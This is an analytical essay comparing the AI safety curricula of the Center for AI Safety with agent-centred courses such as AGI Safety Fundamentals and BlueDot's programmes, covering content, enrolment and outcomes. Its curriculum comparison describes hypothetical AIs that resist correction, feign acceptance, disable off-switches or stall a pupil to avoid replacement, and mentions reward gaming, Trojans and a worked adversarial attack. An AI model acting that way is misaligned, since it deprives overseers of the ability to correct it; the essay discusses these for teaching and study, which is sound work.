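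Some categories are debatable. Dalton's project uses a technical method, testing models in simulated situations, but it depends on a view about which decisions are ethical. Four technical projects out of eight is still a surprising share for a course that required no technical background. A participant who spent five hours a week on a project had about 20 hours in all. That is too little time to learn the Gauss-Newton method (a way of fitting a model to data) from scratch and then study how it behaves under attack, so Jiang probably already knew the mathematics. The course seems to have attracted engineers as well as the newcomers it was designed for.

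None of the three projects that CAIS featured from the summer round is about policy, although Edson had written to political scientists just before it. Three projects are too few to show that the appeal failed. CAIS chose the eight projects because it thought they were good, so they are evidence of what the strongest participants could do in a month rather than of typical work.

### The Coursera course

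On 13 October 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks announced a course that anyone can start without applying to CAIS. Hendrycks condensed and updated the textbook for this course, Introduction to AI Safety, which is free on Coursera and has three modules:

1. What AI can do today, and what drives its progress.
2. The major risks from AI.
3. Strategies for governing AI.

These modules correspond most closely to three of the book's eight chapters, on how AI works, catastrophic risks and governance. Those chapters take up 161 of the book's 488 pages. The other five chapters, on single-agent safety, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and collective action, have no module of their own. The new course could still cover some of this material, since it would be difficult to explain the risks from an AI race without any game theory. But a student who wants the prisoner's dilemma worked out in full,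 or the arguments about which values an AI should promote, will probably still need the book.

The choice of modules also affects how soon the course will go out of date, because current AI abilities and policy change faster than the general frameworks that fill much of the book. An online course is easier to revise than a printed book, but it still needs ongoing updates.

CAIS has not announced how many people have enrolled. The course was less than two months old at the beginning of December 2026, so it was too early to know how many people would finish it.

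### Whether the groups still meet

It is unclear whether CAIS still runs the course with facilitators. The last round with announced dates ended on 1 February 2026. CAIS's *Field Building Projects* lists the textbook and online course as an active project but gives no dates. It also describes the eight-week technical course as though people could still join, although that course has no known round after August 2023, so the listing is weak evidence that facilitated groups are still meeting.

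The front page of the textbook's website now sends visitors to Coursera first. The headlines and subtitles of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* from June to November 2026 mention only one new course, on Coursera, and no new round of the older course. CAIS could have advertised a round elsewhere, as it did through the political scientists' mailing list. If CAIS has replaced the groups with self-paced study, its earlier programmes help to assess the trade-off.

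Recorded lectures can serve 24,000 people almost as easily as 240, while a facilitated round has fixed dates, a deadline and a limited number of places. If CAIS divided 240 people into groups of eight, it would need 30 groups, and nine weekly one-hour meetings for each group would take 270 hours of facilitators' time. At the $30 an hour that CAIS offered facilitators of the technical course in 2022, this would cost $8,100, or about $34 per participant, not counting preparation. That is a modest sum, but finding enough people who know the subject and can lead a discussion is harder, and the difficulty grows with every group.

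High enrolment matters less if most people stop after the first video. If only one in 20 people finished the self-paced course, 2,880 would have to enrol to produce 144 graduates, the same number as a facilitated round of 240 in which 60% finished. Graduates of the facilitated course would also have done more work, because it was much longer and ended with a project. Hendrycks mentions no project in describing the Coursera course.

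Deadlines and other people help students to keep going. CAIS recognised this when it advertised taught rounds of its technical course, whose lectures were already free online, for people who wanted "additional support, community, and accountability". Woodside had wanted staff to contact 2022 scholars who fell behind, but nobody does this for a person studying alone. That person can, however, stop for a month because of illness or trouble at home and then come back, and so has less reason to give up.

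In *reflections on lens academy ai risk fundamentals*, a participant in another organisation's course describes in more detail what a group adds. The writer was assigned to a private chat group before the course began and expected little more than announcements. Instead, people shared papers and podcasts there, and some disagreements continued for several days after the weekly meeting. The writer also came to appreciate having an accountability partner. This is only one satisfied student's account, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from the other students rather than the teacher.

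Discussion matters especially for this textbook because it argues for a position. Someone reading the book alone gets only Hendrycks's case and his replies to objections. In a group, a lawyer could question what he writes about the law, and an economist could ask whether AI companies are really in a prisoner's dilemma. Facilitators may be less likely to challenge the book's main claims, since many of them probably come from the field. The ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* describes one facilitator, Chris Leong, as a long-time member of the AI safety community. He has facilitated for CAIS and for BlueDot, another organisation that teaches the subject, though his biography does not name the courses.

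A university society or a few colleagues could organise their own group, without CAIS, and go through the Coursera modules together. This would restore the discussion and some of the accountability at no cost. One of them would have to be willing to lead it, because the scholars' unsupervised breakout rooms in 2022 showed that a group does not guarantee a good discussion.

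## The move from machine learning to social science, and the 2026 fellowship

The technical course in early 2023 required homework and coding tasks every week, according to *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*. The textbook course that followed in 2024 had no coding, and participants did not need to know what a neural network was. It is less clear how far the subject had changed, because much of the textbook grew out of lectures that Hendrycks had prepared for machine-learning students.

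### From lectures to chapters

Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety made up most of the 2022 course. TW123 and colleagues planned 23 lectures, with 13 on these four areas and one on the balance between safety and capabilities, together 61% of the lectures. In the textbook, Hendrycks covers the same five subjects in Chapter 3, which takes up 61 of 488 pages, or an eighth of the book. Lectures and pages are different units, and the book covers the topics of two of the 14 lectures at much greater length elsewhere. Without those two lectures, the share still falls from about half to an eighth.

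The table shows where the main lectures went. Page counts for parts of chapters are approximate.

| 2022 lectures | Successor in the textbook | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning Review (optional) | Chapter 2, now a first introduction | 64 |
| Risk Decomposition; Accident Models; Black Swans | Chapter 4 | 62 |
| Adversarial Robustness | A part of Chapter 3 | 4 |
| Anomaly Detection | A part of Chapter 3, shared with evaluations | 1 |
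| Trojans | A part of Chapter 3, shared with other security threats | 1 |
| Interpretable Uncertainty | No heading of its own | – |
| Power Aversion (slides only) | A part of Chapter 3 on power | 10 |
| Machine Ethics | Chapter 6 | 79 |
| Cooperative AI; Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans | Chapter 7 | 84 |
| X-Risk Overview; Possible Existential Hazards | Chapter 1 | 48 |
| None | Chapter 5, on complex systems | 41 |
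| None | Chapter 8, on governance | 49 |

Hendrycks made the largest cuts to the topics for which the 2022 students had written code. Anomaly detection and Trojans now get about a page each. He gave power-seeking more space. CAIS had kept postponing that lecture because there were so few experiments to teach, but the book did not depend on experiments.

The textbook also opens with the full argument about catastrophe, which CAIS had kept for the end of the technical course because it expected sceptical students. Someone who picks up a book about the risks of AI probably wants to know what those risks are before reading about neural networks.

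About 138 pages, or 28% of the book, cover material that had no real counterpart in 2022. They consist of the material on complex systems and governance, about 33 pages on law, fairness and markets in Chapter 6, and about 15 pages on conflict and bargaining in Chapter 7. This total slightly overstates how much was new, since TW123 and colleagues had based their lectures on hazards partly on an earlier post, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*.

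About seven tenths of the textbook develops subjects that CAIS was already teaching in the course, although a single lecture sometimes became a whole chapter. The skills students learn changed more than the subjects did. The book's website has videos, slides, quizzes and discussion questions, but a student can finish Chapter 3 able to explain what a Trojan is without having searched a model for one.

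CAIS's technical course is still free online. CAIS also lists a $2,000 scholarship for undergraduates and master's students who have a mentor for ML safety research, and a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. These help people who can already do technical work, or nearly can. For beginners, CAIS has put its recent effort into the textbook and the courses based on it.

### Why CAIS widened its teaching

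One reason for the move to social science was already present in 2022. TW123 and colleagues wrote in their description of the lecture on cooperative AI that aligning each of many AI systems may not be enough to produce a good outcome. Two obedient systems that serve hostile governments could still start a war between those governments.

By 2024 the argument had come to cover everyone who makes decisions about AI, including developers, policymakers and militaries. The Center for AI Safety wrote that these groups shape the conditions in which people build and use the technology, so students need to understand how the groups affect one another. Its separate reason for teaching ethics was that even if engineers make AI safe, someone still has to decide what it should be used for.

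CAIS then began to look for specialists as well as students. In 2025 it started AI Frontiers, a publication for expert opinion. Katzke explained in *AI Safety Newsletter 51* that AI affects jobs, health and national security, and that dealing with these effects takes several kinds of expertise. In one of the first AI Frontiers articles, Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race to build superintelligence would damage US national security.

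In its call for the 2026 fellowship, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) went further, saying it expected some of the most important insights to come from people trained to think about markets, legal systems and international politics. It added that research on how advanced AI will affect society is at an early stage, so timely work can have an unusually large influence on the field. CAIS had used much the same reasoning in its 2023 cost-effectiveness models to justify valuing early technical research highly. If the argument is sound, it may now favour economists and lawyers, provided that they are working on the problem in smaller numbers than machine-learning researchers.

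CAIS's research has changed less than its teaching. CAIS's *Research Projects* still describes the aim as solving "the technical challenge at the heart of AI safety", with conceptual research as an addition. In September 2026 CAIS released CheatBench, a benchmark that measures how AI agents game their rewards, a form of the proxy gaming that Hendrycks taught in 2022.

### Institutions or technical skill

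A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it. Suppose ten developers each create the same amount of risk, and researchers have a method that halves the risk from any developer who adopts it. If four adopt it, the total risk falls by 20%. A law that made the other six adopt it would bring the reduction to 50% without any new research. If researchers instead improved the method until it removed 80% of each adopter's risk, but only four developers used it, the reduction would be 32%.

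In this example the law does more good than the better method. This is the best argument for teaching people about competition and regulation. It is strongest for methods that cost a company money or reduce performance, because competitors have a reason not to use them. The robust but less accurate image classifiers of 2022 are an example.

But the same arithmetic shows why technical work matters. If the method did nothing, all ten developers could adopt it and the risk wouldn't change. A regulator who wants to require a test for deception needs someone to invent a test that a deceptive model can't pass. Anyone who thinks such methods don't yet exist will want more people who can build them, and will worry that a course without code produces graduates who can discuss the problem but not work on it.

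CAIS's own recruitment gives this worry some support. In its advertisement *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2026)*, CAIS asked for students who could set up and debug machine-learning experiments and had co-authored a paper at a leading conference. In a later version, it said that it gave empirical research a lot of weight, and named adversarial robustness and calibration among the relevant areas. The 2022 course covered both in lectures, while the textbook gives adversarial examples about four pages and has no heading for calibration. Neither course would have been enough to win the internship, but the technical one would have brought a student considerably closer.

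CAIS has not published an estimate of whether its broader programmes are more valuable than the earlier ones. Its 2023 cost-effectiveness models cannot determine this because they counted only technical research.

Whether the broader teaching reduces technical talent depends on who takes it. Engineers who take the textbook course instead of a technical one may miss technical training, and the projects featured from 2025 suggest that some engineers did take the textbook course. Diplomats who read the textbook were unlikely to have spent that time training neural networks anyway.

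Writing and teaching the textbook also took time. Hendrycks and his staff could have spent some of it updating the technical lectures, most of which CAIS recorded in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Other organisations can make up part of the difference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, names two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. It also lists research institutes, many of which offer long fellowships or visits. CAIS therefore no longer has to train every technical newcomer itself, which makes the move towards social science easier to defend than it would have been in 2022. But mentoring doesn't replace introductory lectures, because students usually have to know the basics before anyone will supervise their project.

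### The AI and Society Fellowship

CAIS had used its textbook to teach economics, law and international relations to newcomers. In 2026 it began paying specialists in those subjects to do new research on AI. The AI and Society Fellowship ran in person at CAIS's San Francisco offices from 1 June to 21 August. It covered three questions: how AI may change the distribution of power and wealth, how the public can oversee AI developers and hold them to account, and how states compete over technology.

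The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) offered each fellow $25,000, travel to and from San Francisco, and lunch and dinner at the office. It was open to professors of any rank, people who held or were studying for a PhD or a JD (a US law degree), and researchers with equivalent experience. Besides the three main disciplines, CAIS welcomed related ones such as political philosophy and security studies. Applicants needed a record of good research, but it did not have to be about AI.

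CAIS asked applicants for a CV, a writing sample, a short research proposal and a statement of what they hoped to get from the fellowship. Applications closed on 24 March. CAIS interviewed some candidates remotely and promised decisions by mid-April. It preferred people who already had some idea of how advanced AI affects their discipline, because a three-month fellowship leaves little time to find a topic.

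Fellows chose and directed their own projects, with advice from CAIS staff. CAIS was especially interested in work that could produce something within three to six months, even if the project continued afterwards. By the end of August, each fellow was supposed to have a substantial interim result and present it at a closing workshop for the other fellows and invited academics. The result could later become a journal article, a blog post or a series of lectures. CAIS said it would also accept a course designed to help others in the fellow's discipline engage with these questions. A law professor, for example, could use such a course to reach law students who would never apply to a programme run by an AI safety organisation.

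The fellowship's longer-term purpose was to give scholars the time and company they needed to turn their research towards AI. Most of the philosophers in the 2023 fellowship kept working on AI afterwards, which is somewhat encouraging, but it is less clear that a shorter stay will have the same effect.

### How the terms changed after 2023

CAIS presented the new fellowship as building on the one for philosophers and described the two as similar in size, but their terms were otherwise quite different.

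| | Philosophy Fellowship, 2023 | AI and Society Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Disciplines | Philosophy | Economics, law, international relations and related fields |
| Advertised payment | $60,000, plus $20,000 for housing | $25,000, with no separate housing money |
| Payment per week, without the housing money | $2,000 | About $2,083 |
| Previous work on AI | Not required | Not required |
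| Expected output | Published analysis of ideas in AI safety | An interim result by the end, to develop further |

The weekly payment was almost the same, but fellows in 2026 had to pay their own rent from it. At the 2023 rate, 12 weeks of housing money would have come to $8,000. A fellow who spent that much on rent would have had $17,000 left, or about $1,417 a week. CAIS said it would consider extra help for people in need only in exceptional cases.

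A shorter fellowship costs much less. Twelve people at $25,000 each would receive $300,000, compared with $960,000 at the rate advertised to the philosophers. A summer fellowship also suits professors and doctoral students better, because June to August falls within the summer break at most American universities, so professors can attend without giving up a term's teaching.

But the shorter fellowship gives fellows less time to learn from one another. The philosophers had seven months together, and several of them wrote papers jointly. Two economists who met in June 2026 would have had to agree on a question, do the work and present it by late August. Given that schedule, CAIS was realistic in asking for an interim result instead of a finished paper.

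### Speakers, fellows and results

CAIS announced eight guest speakers before the programme began, with more to follow. Three were law professors, from Alabama, Minnesota and Utah, and two were economists, from Stanford and Virginia. The others were a political scientist from Pennsylvania and two professors from Johns Hopkins, one of international affairs and one of AI alignment and governance. In 2023, four of the 13 guest speakers were machine-learning researchers. The philosophers therefore probably heard more about how models work than the social scientists did, unless the later speakers or CAIS's own researchers made up the difference.

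Christian Turner, an associate professor of law, was one of the fellows. The University of Georgia School of Law reported that Turner would study AI governance in San Francisco. Earlier in 2026, Turner had spent a week in Tbilisi at the Georgian Institute of Public Affairs, training staff in AI and helping to draft rules for its use at the university. This experience fits CAIS's preference for applicants who had already thought about the subject.

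CAIS does not appear to have published a list of the other fellows. In November 2026 CAIS still showed the fellowship on its home page with the March application deadline, and its selection of recent conceptual research included nothing later than 1 June, the day the fellows were due to start. That selection is a poor guide to what fellows write, because it includes only one paper from the philosophers' time at CAIS, the survey of AI deception. Turner and the others may also have published work under their own universities' names.

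CAIS was already counting the philosophers' papers about two months after they left, but it had published no such count for the 2026 fellows three months after their programme ended. The 2026 fellows had less than half as much time in San Francisco, however, and if CAIS's target of three to six months ran from their first day, it did not expire until the beginning of December.

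## How the CAIS curricula compare with courses centred on a misaligned agent

While CAIS was developing its courses, thousands of people learned about AI safety from a different curriculum, AGI Safety Fundamentals. It is the best-known agent-centred course. Such courses are organised around how a single capable AI might come to pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how its makers could prevent this.

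### AGI Safety Fundamentals and its successors

The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, where newcomers kept leaving because they could not follow the papers, and experienced members kept explaining the same basics. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to compile a structured set of readings. Effective Altruism Cambridge tested it from January to March 2021 with ten people who led AI safety groups elsewhere. The main organiser expected about 50 applications for the next round, but about 260 people applied. That round ran online in summer 2021, with 168 participants and 28 facilitators.

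Participants read for about two hours a week and met for an hour and a half in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. After seven weeks, they could spend about ten hours on their own project. The organisers grouped people with similar technical knowledge, using a scheduling algorithm by Thomas Woodside, who managed CAIS's summer programme a year later.

Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, promised a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and of some research that aims to solve it. He revised the readings several times. After an optional introduction to machine learning, the main units in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) were:

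1. Artificial general intelligence: what it is and when it might arrive.
2. Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence: developers may reward the wrong behaviour, and agents with very different goals may all find power useful.
3. Goal misgeneralisation: a system may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, like the simulated mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese.
4. Task decomposition: people who can't judge a summary of a whole book may still be able to judge summaries of its chapters.
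5. Adversarial techniques: for example, two AI systems debate a question so that a person can spot the weaker case.
6. Interpretability: researchers examine what happens inside a model.
7. Governance.
8. Agent foundations: mathematical work on what an agent is.

BlueDot Impact, which the Cambridge organisers founded in 2022, took over the course. The course also influenced others that BlueDot did not run. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 2023 plan to offer students at Queens College, New York, an alternative to this curriculum, but still recommend it to them at the end. In summer 2026 MAIA, a student group at MIT, was running a reading group under the old name. Its programme, in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals before a wider range of threats, including bioterrorism.

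Google DeepMind's alignment researchers released a much shorter course in February 2025, with about 75 minutes of talks and exercises. About 28 minutes cover why an AI might pursue the wrong goal and what it would then do, 27 cover DeepMind's technical methods for preventing this, and 18 cover governance, mainly safety practices and tests for dangerous abilities.

### The curricula side by side

| | AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 to 2023 | CAIS technical course, 2022 to 2023 | CAIS textbook course, from 2024 |
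|---|---|---|---|
| First problem students meet | What AGI is, then how it could acquire the wrong goals | How accidents happen in dangerous systems | Four sources of catastrophe, starting with malicious use |
| Share on one AI's goals and how to shape or check them | About 73% of reading time | About 35% of lectures | About 11% of pages |
| Prerequisites | None, though the organisers preferred technical backgrounds | Ability to train a neural network | None |
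| Exercises | Questions for reflection, optional project | Written questions and five coding assignments | Quizzes, discussion questions, project |
| Misuse and competition | Mostly in one week on governance | Lectures on cyberdefence, cooperation and existential hazards | Much of Chapters 1, 7 and 8 |
| Career it mainly prepares for | Technical alignment research | Machine-learning research on safety | Research or policy work in many disciplines |

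The shares are approximate because they use different units. According to the reading times in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, the five weeks on wrong goals, oversight and interpretability took about 475 of 650 minutes. For CAIS's technical course, I counted the eight lectures on monitoring and alignment out of 23. This count is somewhat high because it includes a lecture on anomaly detection, which is useful for any faulty model, whatever its goals. For the textbook, I counted about 54 pages on rogue AI, monitoring, proxy gaming and alignment. The difference between 73% and 11% is too large to be caused by the counting method.

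The courses differed in their exercises as well as their topics. In 2021, most AGI Safety Fundamentals participants skipped the exercises or found them of little use, partly because facilitators did not bring them up in discussion. Technical students at CAIS had to write code. The CAIS textbook requires no coding, but readers can work through a method by hand in some of its examples.

In one of these, Hendrycks attacks a simple classifier that multiplies ten input numbers by ten weights, each 1 or −1, and adds the results. The total is −3, which the classifier converts into a 5% probability that the input belongs to class A. The attack changes each number by 0.5 in whichever direction raises the total. Ten changes of 0.5 add 5, so the total becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%. Small changes can be so effective on an input with many parts because their effects add up, and a photograph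 has far more than ten parts.

Recent university courses do not clearly belong to either group. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), a graduate course at Harvard, required students to know probability and be able to train a basic neural network. Its 13 planned meetings covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), the security of model weights, economic effects, and military uses. Scheming and deception did not come up until the eighth meeting. At each lecture, a group of students was to present an experiment, such as giving a model an impossible task and observing whether it lied.

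In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak explained the emphasis on experiments by noting that AI researchers have repeatedly found they can improve something once they can measure it. CAIS had designed its technical course on the same principle. Barak added that safety is often harder to measure, because it can depend on worst-case behaviour and on how people and AI systems interact. He also works at OpenAI and told students about this possible conflict of interest.

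Henderson's (2025) Princeton seminar, *COS 598A*, began with robustness and misuse, then spent two weeks on misspecified rewards, misgeneralised goals and oversight. Later weeks covered liability, competition law and economics. The suggested readings included papers from the agent-centred tradition and the papers that introduced the ETHICS dataset and Jiminy Cricket, both of which CAIS's technical course had also covered.

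Most of Henderson's meetings included debates about research papers. One student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticised it, and the rest of the class scored it before and after the debate. Critics had to say which experiment was missing, not just call the experiments unconvincing. This resembles the exercise that CAIS's 2022 scholars liked best, except that here someone also answers the criticism.

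### One question in two courses

The difference is easiest to see in how each curriculum answers a particular question, such as why an AI might resist correction.

In Ngo's course, students built up the answer over several weeks. The readings he compiled for early 2022 began the topic with examples of AI systems that satisfied a badly chosen reward. Students then read an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that an agent might learn the wrong goal even if its reward was right. Next they read Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence, which implies that an agent with almost any goal might resist correction or, if it was too weak to resist, pretend to accept it.

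In DeepMind's course, students think of such cases themselves. One student invented a chess tutor whose real goal is to play as many moves as possible. To avoid being replaced, the tutor prolongs games and slows its pupil's progress, but lets the pupil improve just enough not to give up. It does this without interfering with an off-switch, and the pupil may never notice.

Students in Ngo's course then spent three weeks on possible remedies. An AI might learn its goal from human feedback, so its makers would not have to specify everything in advance. In one design, the AI is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. People might also supervise AI systems with the help of other AI systems, or inspect a model's internals for signs of deception.

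Hendrycks covers much of this argument in the textbook. He uses Stuart Russell's example of a robot that disables its off-switch because it can't fetch coffee if it has been turned off. He also defines power in a way that makes staying switched on valuable. An agent's "prospective power" in a situation is its expected influence on the world from then on:

Power(π, s) = E[ Σ γᵗ |I(sₜ)| ]

Here π is the agent's way of behaving, s is the present situation, I(sₜ) is the agent's impact at step t, and γ is a number that gives later impact less weight. Suppose an AI has an impact of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. If it runs indefinitely, its power is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If someone will switch it off after three steps, its power is 2.71. The formula measures the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad, so a useful medical AI could have as much power as a dangerous one. Showing that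 a powerful AI is a threat also requires an argument about its goals.

The textbook then considers causes of power-seeking outside the agent's own reasoning. People might tell an AI to seek power, for example by asking it to earn as much money as possible by any means. Cautious companies might give their AIs similar instructions because reckless competitors had already done so. *Alignment*, a set of review questions on the book's website, also compares AI systems with states, which may try to protect themselves when no higher authority will protect them. The chapter on collective action adds that AI systems that are hard to switch off could spread because customers depend on them. This could happen even if nobody had given an AI a bad goal and the AI had no plan.

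These explanations call for different remedies. If resistance comes from a goal an AI learned in training, engineers need to improve the training or detect the goal. If it comes from customers' dependence, a regulator could require companies to stay able to replace the system. A student of the agent-centred course would understand the engineering remedies better, while a reader of the textbook would be more likely to think of regulation.

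CAIS also gives readers reasons to doubt the standard argument. Hendrycks writes that power-seeking may emerge only under narrower conditions than earlier discussions assumed. The further reading in *Single Agent Safety*, CAIS's online summary of the chapter, includes the paper on instrumental convergence that Dmitri Gallow wrote as a CAIS fellow. It also includes work by Hubinger and Ngo, so textbook readers who follow the list would still reach much of the agent-centred literature.

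### Depth or breadth

Agent-centred courses spend most of their time on AI that prevents people from correcting it, a failure that could make other failures permanent. While people can still correct an AI, they can respond to a bad instruction or a poor law by changing it. The problem is also hard to learn quickly, because a student has to see why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a good goal, why more intelligence would not necessarily help, and why each proposed remedy might fail. Ngo's course had several weeks for this, with someone to answer questions.

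Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the claim about instrumental convergence that students met in the second week. Agent-centred courses can still be justified, because an AI might acquire a dangerous goal in other ways, but they would need to teach the objections as well as the claim.

Some participants felt that AGI Safety Fundamentals did not examine the case for AI risk enough. In *Thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clifford invited people who had taken the course to share their reflections. One wanted more arguments against the usual case for AI risk, and doubted that a week on adversarial oversight was useful to someone still judging how large the risk was. Another had hoped for more on whether AI posed an existential risk at all, and came away with much the same opinion as before. In 2021 a few participants had also called the readings abstract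 and asked for more about current machine learning. BlueDot responded to Clifford's thread by saying it was working to improve the course. Its current introductory course includes a part called "Examining the objections".

Another advantage of CAIS's broader curriculum is that it covers dangers that would remain even if every AI did exactly as it was told. A government could use obedient AI to watch all its citizens, identify anyone who organised a protest, and write a personal threat to each of them. Better alignment would make this system work more smoothly. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak concentrates on technical safety but accepts that technical means alone cannot prevent mass surveillance or stop AI from strengthening authoritarian governments. Someone who has studied only how to align a model is poorly prepared to address either problem.

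In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the oil and gas engineer who reviewed CAIS's technical course criticised its breadth. The engineer suggested that most of the subject came down to a single problem, that a system trained on an imperfect measure pursues the wrong thing in new conditions. From that point of view, cyberdefence and forecasting were distractions. The engineer wanted the course to begin with a clear statement of the alignment problem, explain how each method would help to solve it, and identify which problems were most urgent.

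Woodside replied that the course's designers rejected the idea of one "hard problem" because they saw many hard problems that researchers would have to work on step by step. Another reader defended the design on practical grounds, arguing that some students cared only about the technical content. If the course kept tying each method to extinction, the reader said, these students might conclude that they had to accept the argument about extinction before they could do the work.

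Woodside's reply explains why the course did not centre on a single problem, but it does not answer the request for priorities. Explaining which problems matter most is more important in a course that covers many than in a course that covers one. CAIS had written about the importance and difficulty of each research area, but in a separate online post that students could easily miss.

The right balance also depends on where the danger comes from. Someone who thinks nearly all of it comes from misaligned agents will find 11% of a textbook far too little. But teaching time should also depend on the work students will go on to do, not only on the size of each risk. A future arms negotiator may need a few hours on misaligned goals and many more on verification and bargaining, even if misaligned AI is the greatest threat a treaty would address. A future alignment researcher would need roughly the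 reverse.

### How the contrast faded

The two approaches were never completely separate. In summer 2021, some groups in AGI Safety Fundamentals replaced the last three weeks with governance readings, and the next round had a full governance track. By late 2024, BlueDot also taught biosecurity.

A larger change came in 2025. BlueDot Impact decided that its courses were not comprehensive enough after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model whose results surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff interviewed more than 50 people in the field and then planned new courses around defence in depth, the principle that Hendrycks had taught in the textbook's chapter on safety engineering. They described five layers:

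- Prevent people from training unacceptably dangerous models, for instance through treaties and control of computing power.
- Detect dangerous abilities and actions.
- Constrain what a dangerous AI can do.
- Withstand attacks that use AI, for instance with better biosecurity.
- Adapt the economy and public institutions to advanced AI.

The course had once been named after alignment, but alignment was now one of several methods in the third layer. BlueDot wanted to train treaty negotiators, economists and crisis responders as well as alignment researchers. CAIS had said something similar about its textbook a year earlier.

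Most BlueDot Impact students now start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course that runs over five days or five weeks and is open to people from any background. The first unit covers the race to build AGI, including problems of competition and coordination. The third covers loss of control alongside authoritarianism and the misuse of biology. An earlier version offered a choice of four threats: concentrated power, gradual disempowerment (in which people slowly lose influence as they hand work over to AI), pandemics, and the collapse of critical infrastructure. It had no separate option for an AI that suddenly turns against its makers. At that time, a newcomer might have learned more about that danger from CAIS's textbook than from *AGI Strategy*, even though *AGI Strategy* was the successor to the leading agent-centred course.

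BlueDot Impact keeps the older emphasis in *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers. It covers alignment, interpretability, oversight and AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it has bad goals. It has no unit on the mathematical work on agents that was in the 2023 course. Students need only a basic idea of how language models are trained, which they can get from a two-hour introduction.

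This means more people qualify for the course than for CAIS's technical course, but it is less practical. CAIS's 2022 students had coding assignments within their course, whereas people here who want to build something can go on to a separate 30-hour project with an expert mentor. BlueDot Impact gives priority for the project to graduates of its own technical course, and lets people who are not comfortable with code write an essay instead.

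### Which approach teaches better?

Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches with similar students and the same test. The nearest figures come from the organisers' own surveys.

In 2021 about 120 of the 168 participants in the Cambridge course AGI Safety Fundamentals, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. About 60% of the students in CAIS's 2022 summer programme graduated. These rates don't show which course held people's attention better, because the requirements and incentives differed. The Cambridge course took about five hours a week and its figure counts attendance alone, while CAIS's students worked several times as long, had to pass assignments and were paid to finish.

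Changes of opinion are just as hard to compare, because the two surveys used different questions. Of the 83 people who answered the Cambridge survey, 42% had become more concerned about the risks of AI, 49% had not changed their view, and 5% had become less concerned. In CAIS's survey, 70% of graduates had come to see AI safety as more important. A person can come to see AI safety as more important without thinking the risks are greater.

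Missing answers add more uncertainty. About 35 people in the Cambridge survey had become more concerned. The share among all participants would be 21% if none of the 85 who didn't respond had become more concerned, and 71% if all of them had. The equivalent range for CAIS's scholars is 42% to 82%, so the two ranges overlap widely. A course that makes more people concerned also hasn't necessarily taught them more.

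The published totals for participants' careers are too imprecise to compare the curricula. In 2025 BlueDot estimated that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them worked in "high-impact jobs". By late 2026 it put the number trained at more than 10,000, with "100s" working on making AI go well. The second description may be narrower than the first, so the figures do not show a decline. The totals also reflect more than the curriculum, because BlueDot looks for promising participants during the course, introduces them to employers and gives some of them grants. Many participants had probably planned to enter the field before they applied.

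A fair comparison would randomly assign similar applicants to the two curricula and test them on the same tasks some months later. The choice of tasks could still determine the result. Ngo's students should do better at explaining how an AI might hide a bad goal, CAIS's technical students at finding a Trojan, and readers of the textbook at predicting how two rival companies would respond to a new safety law.
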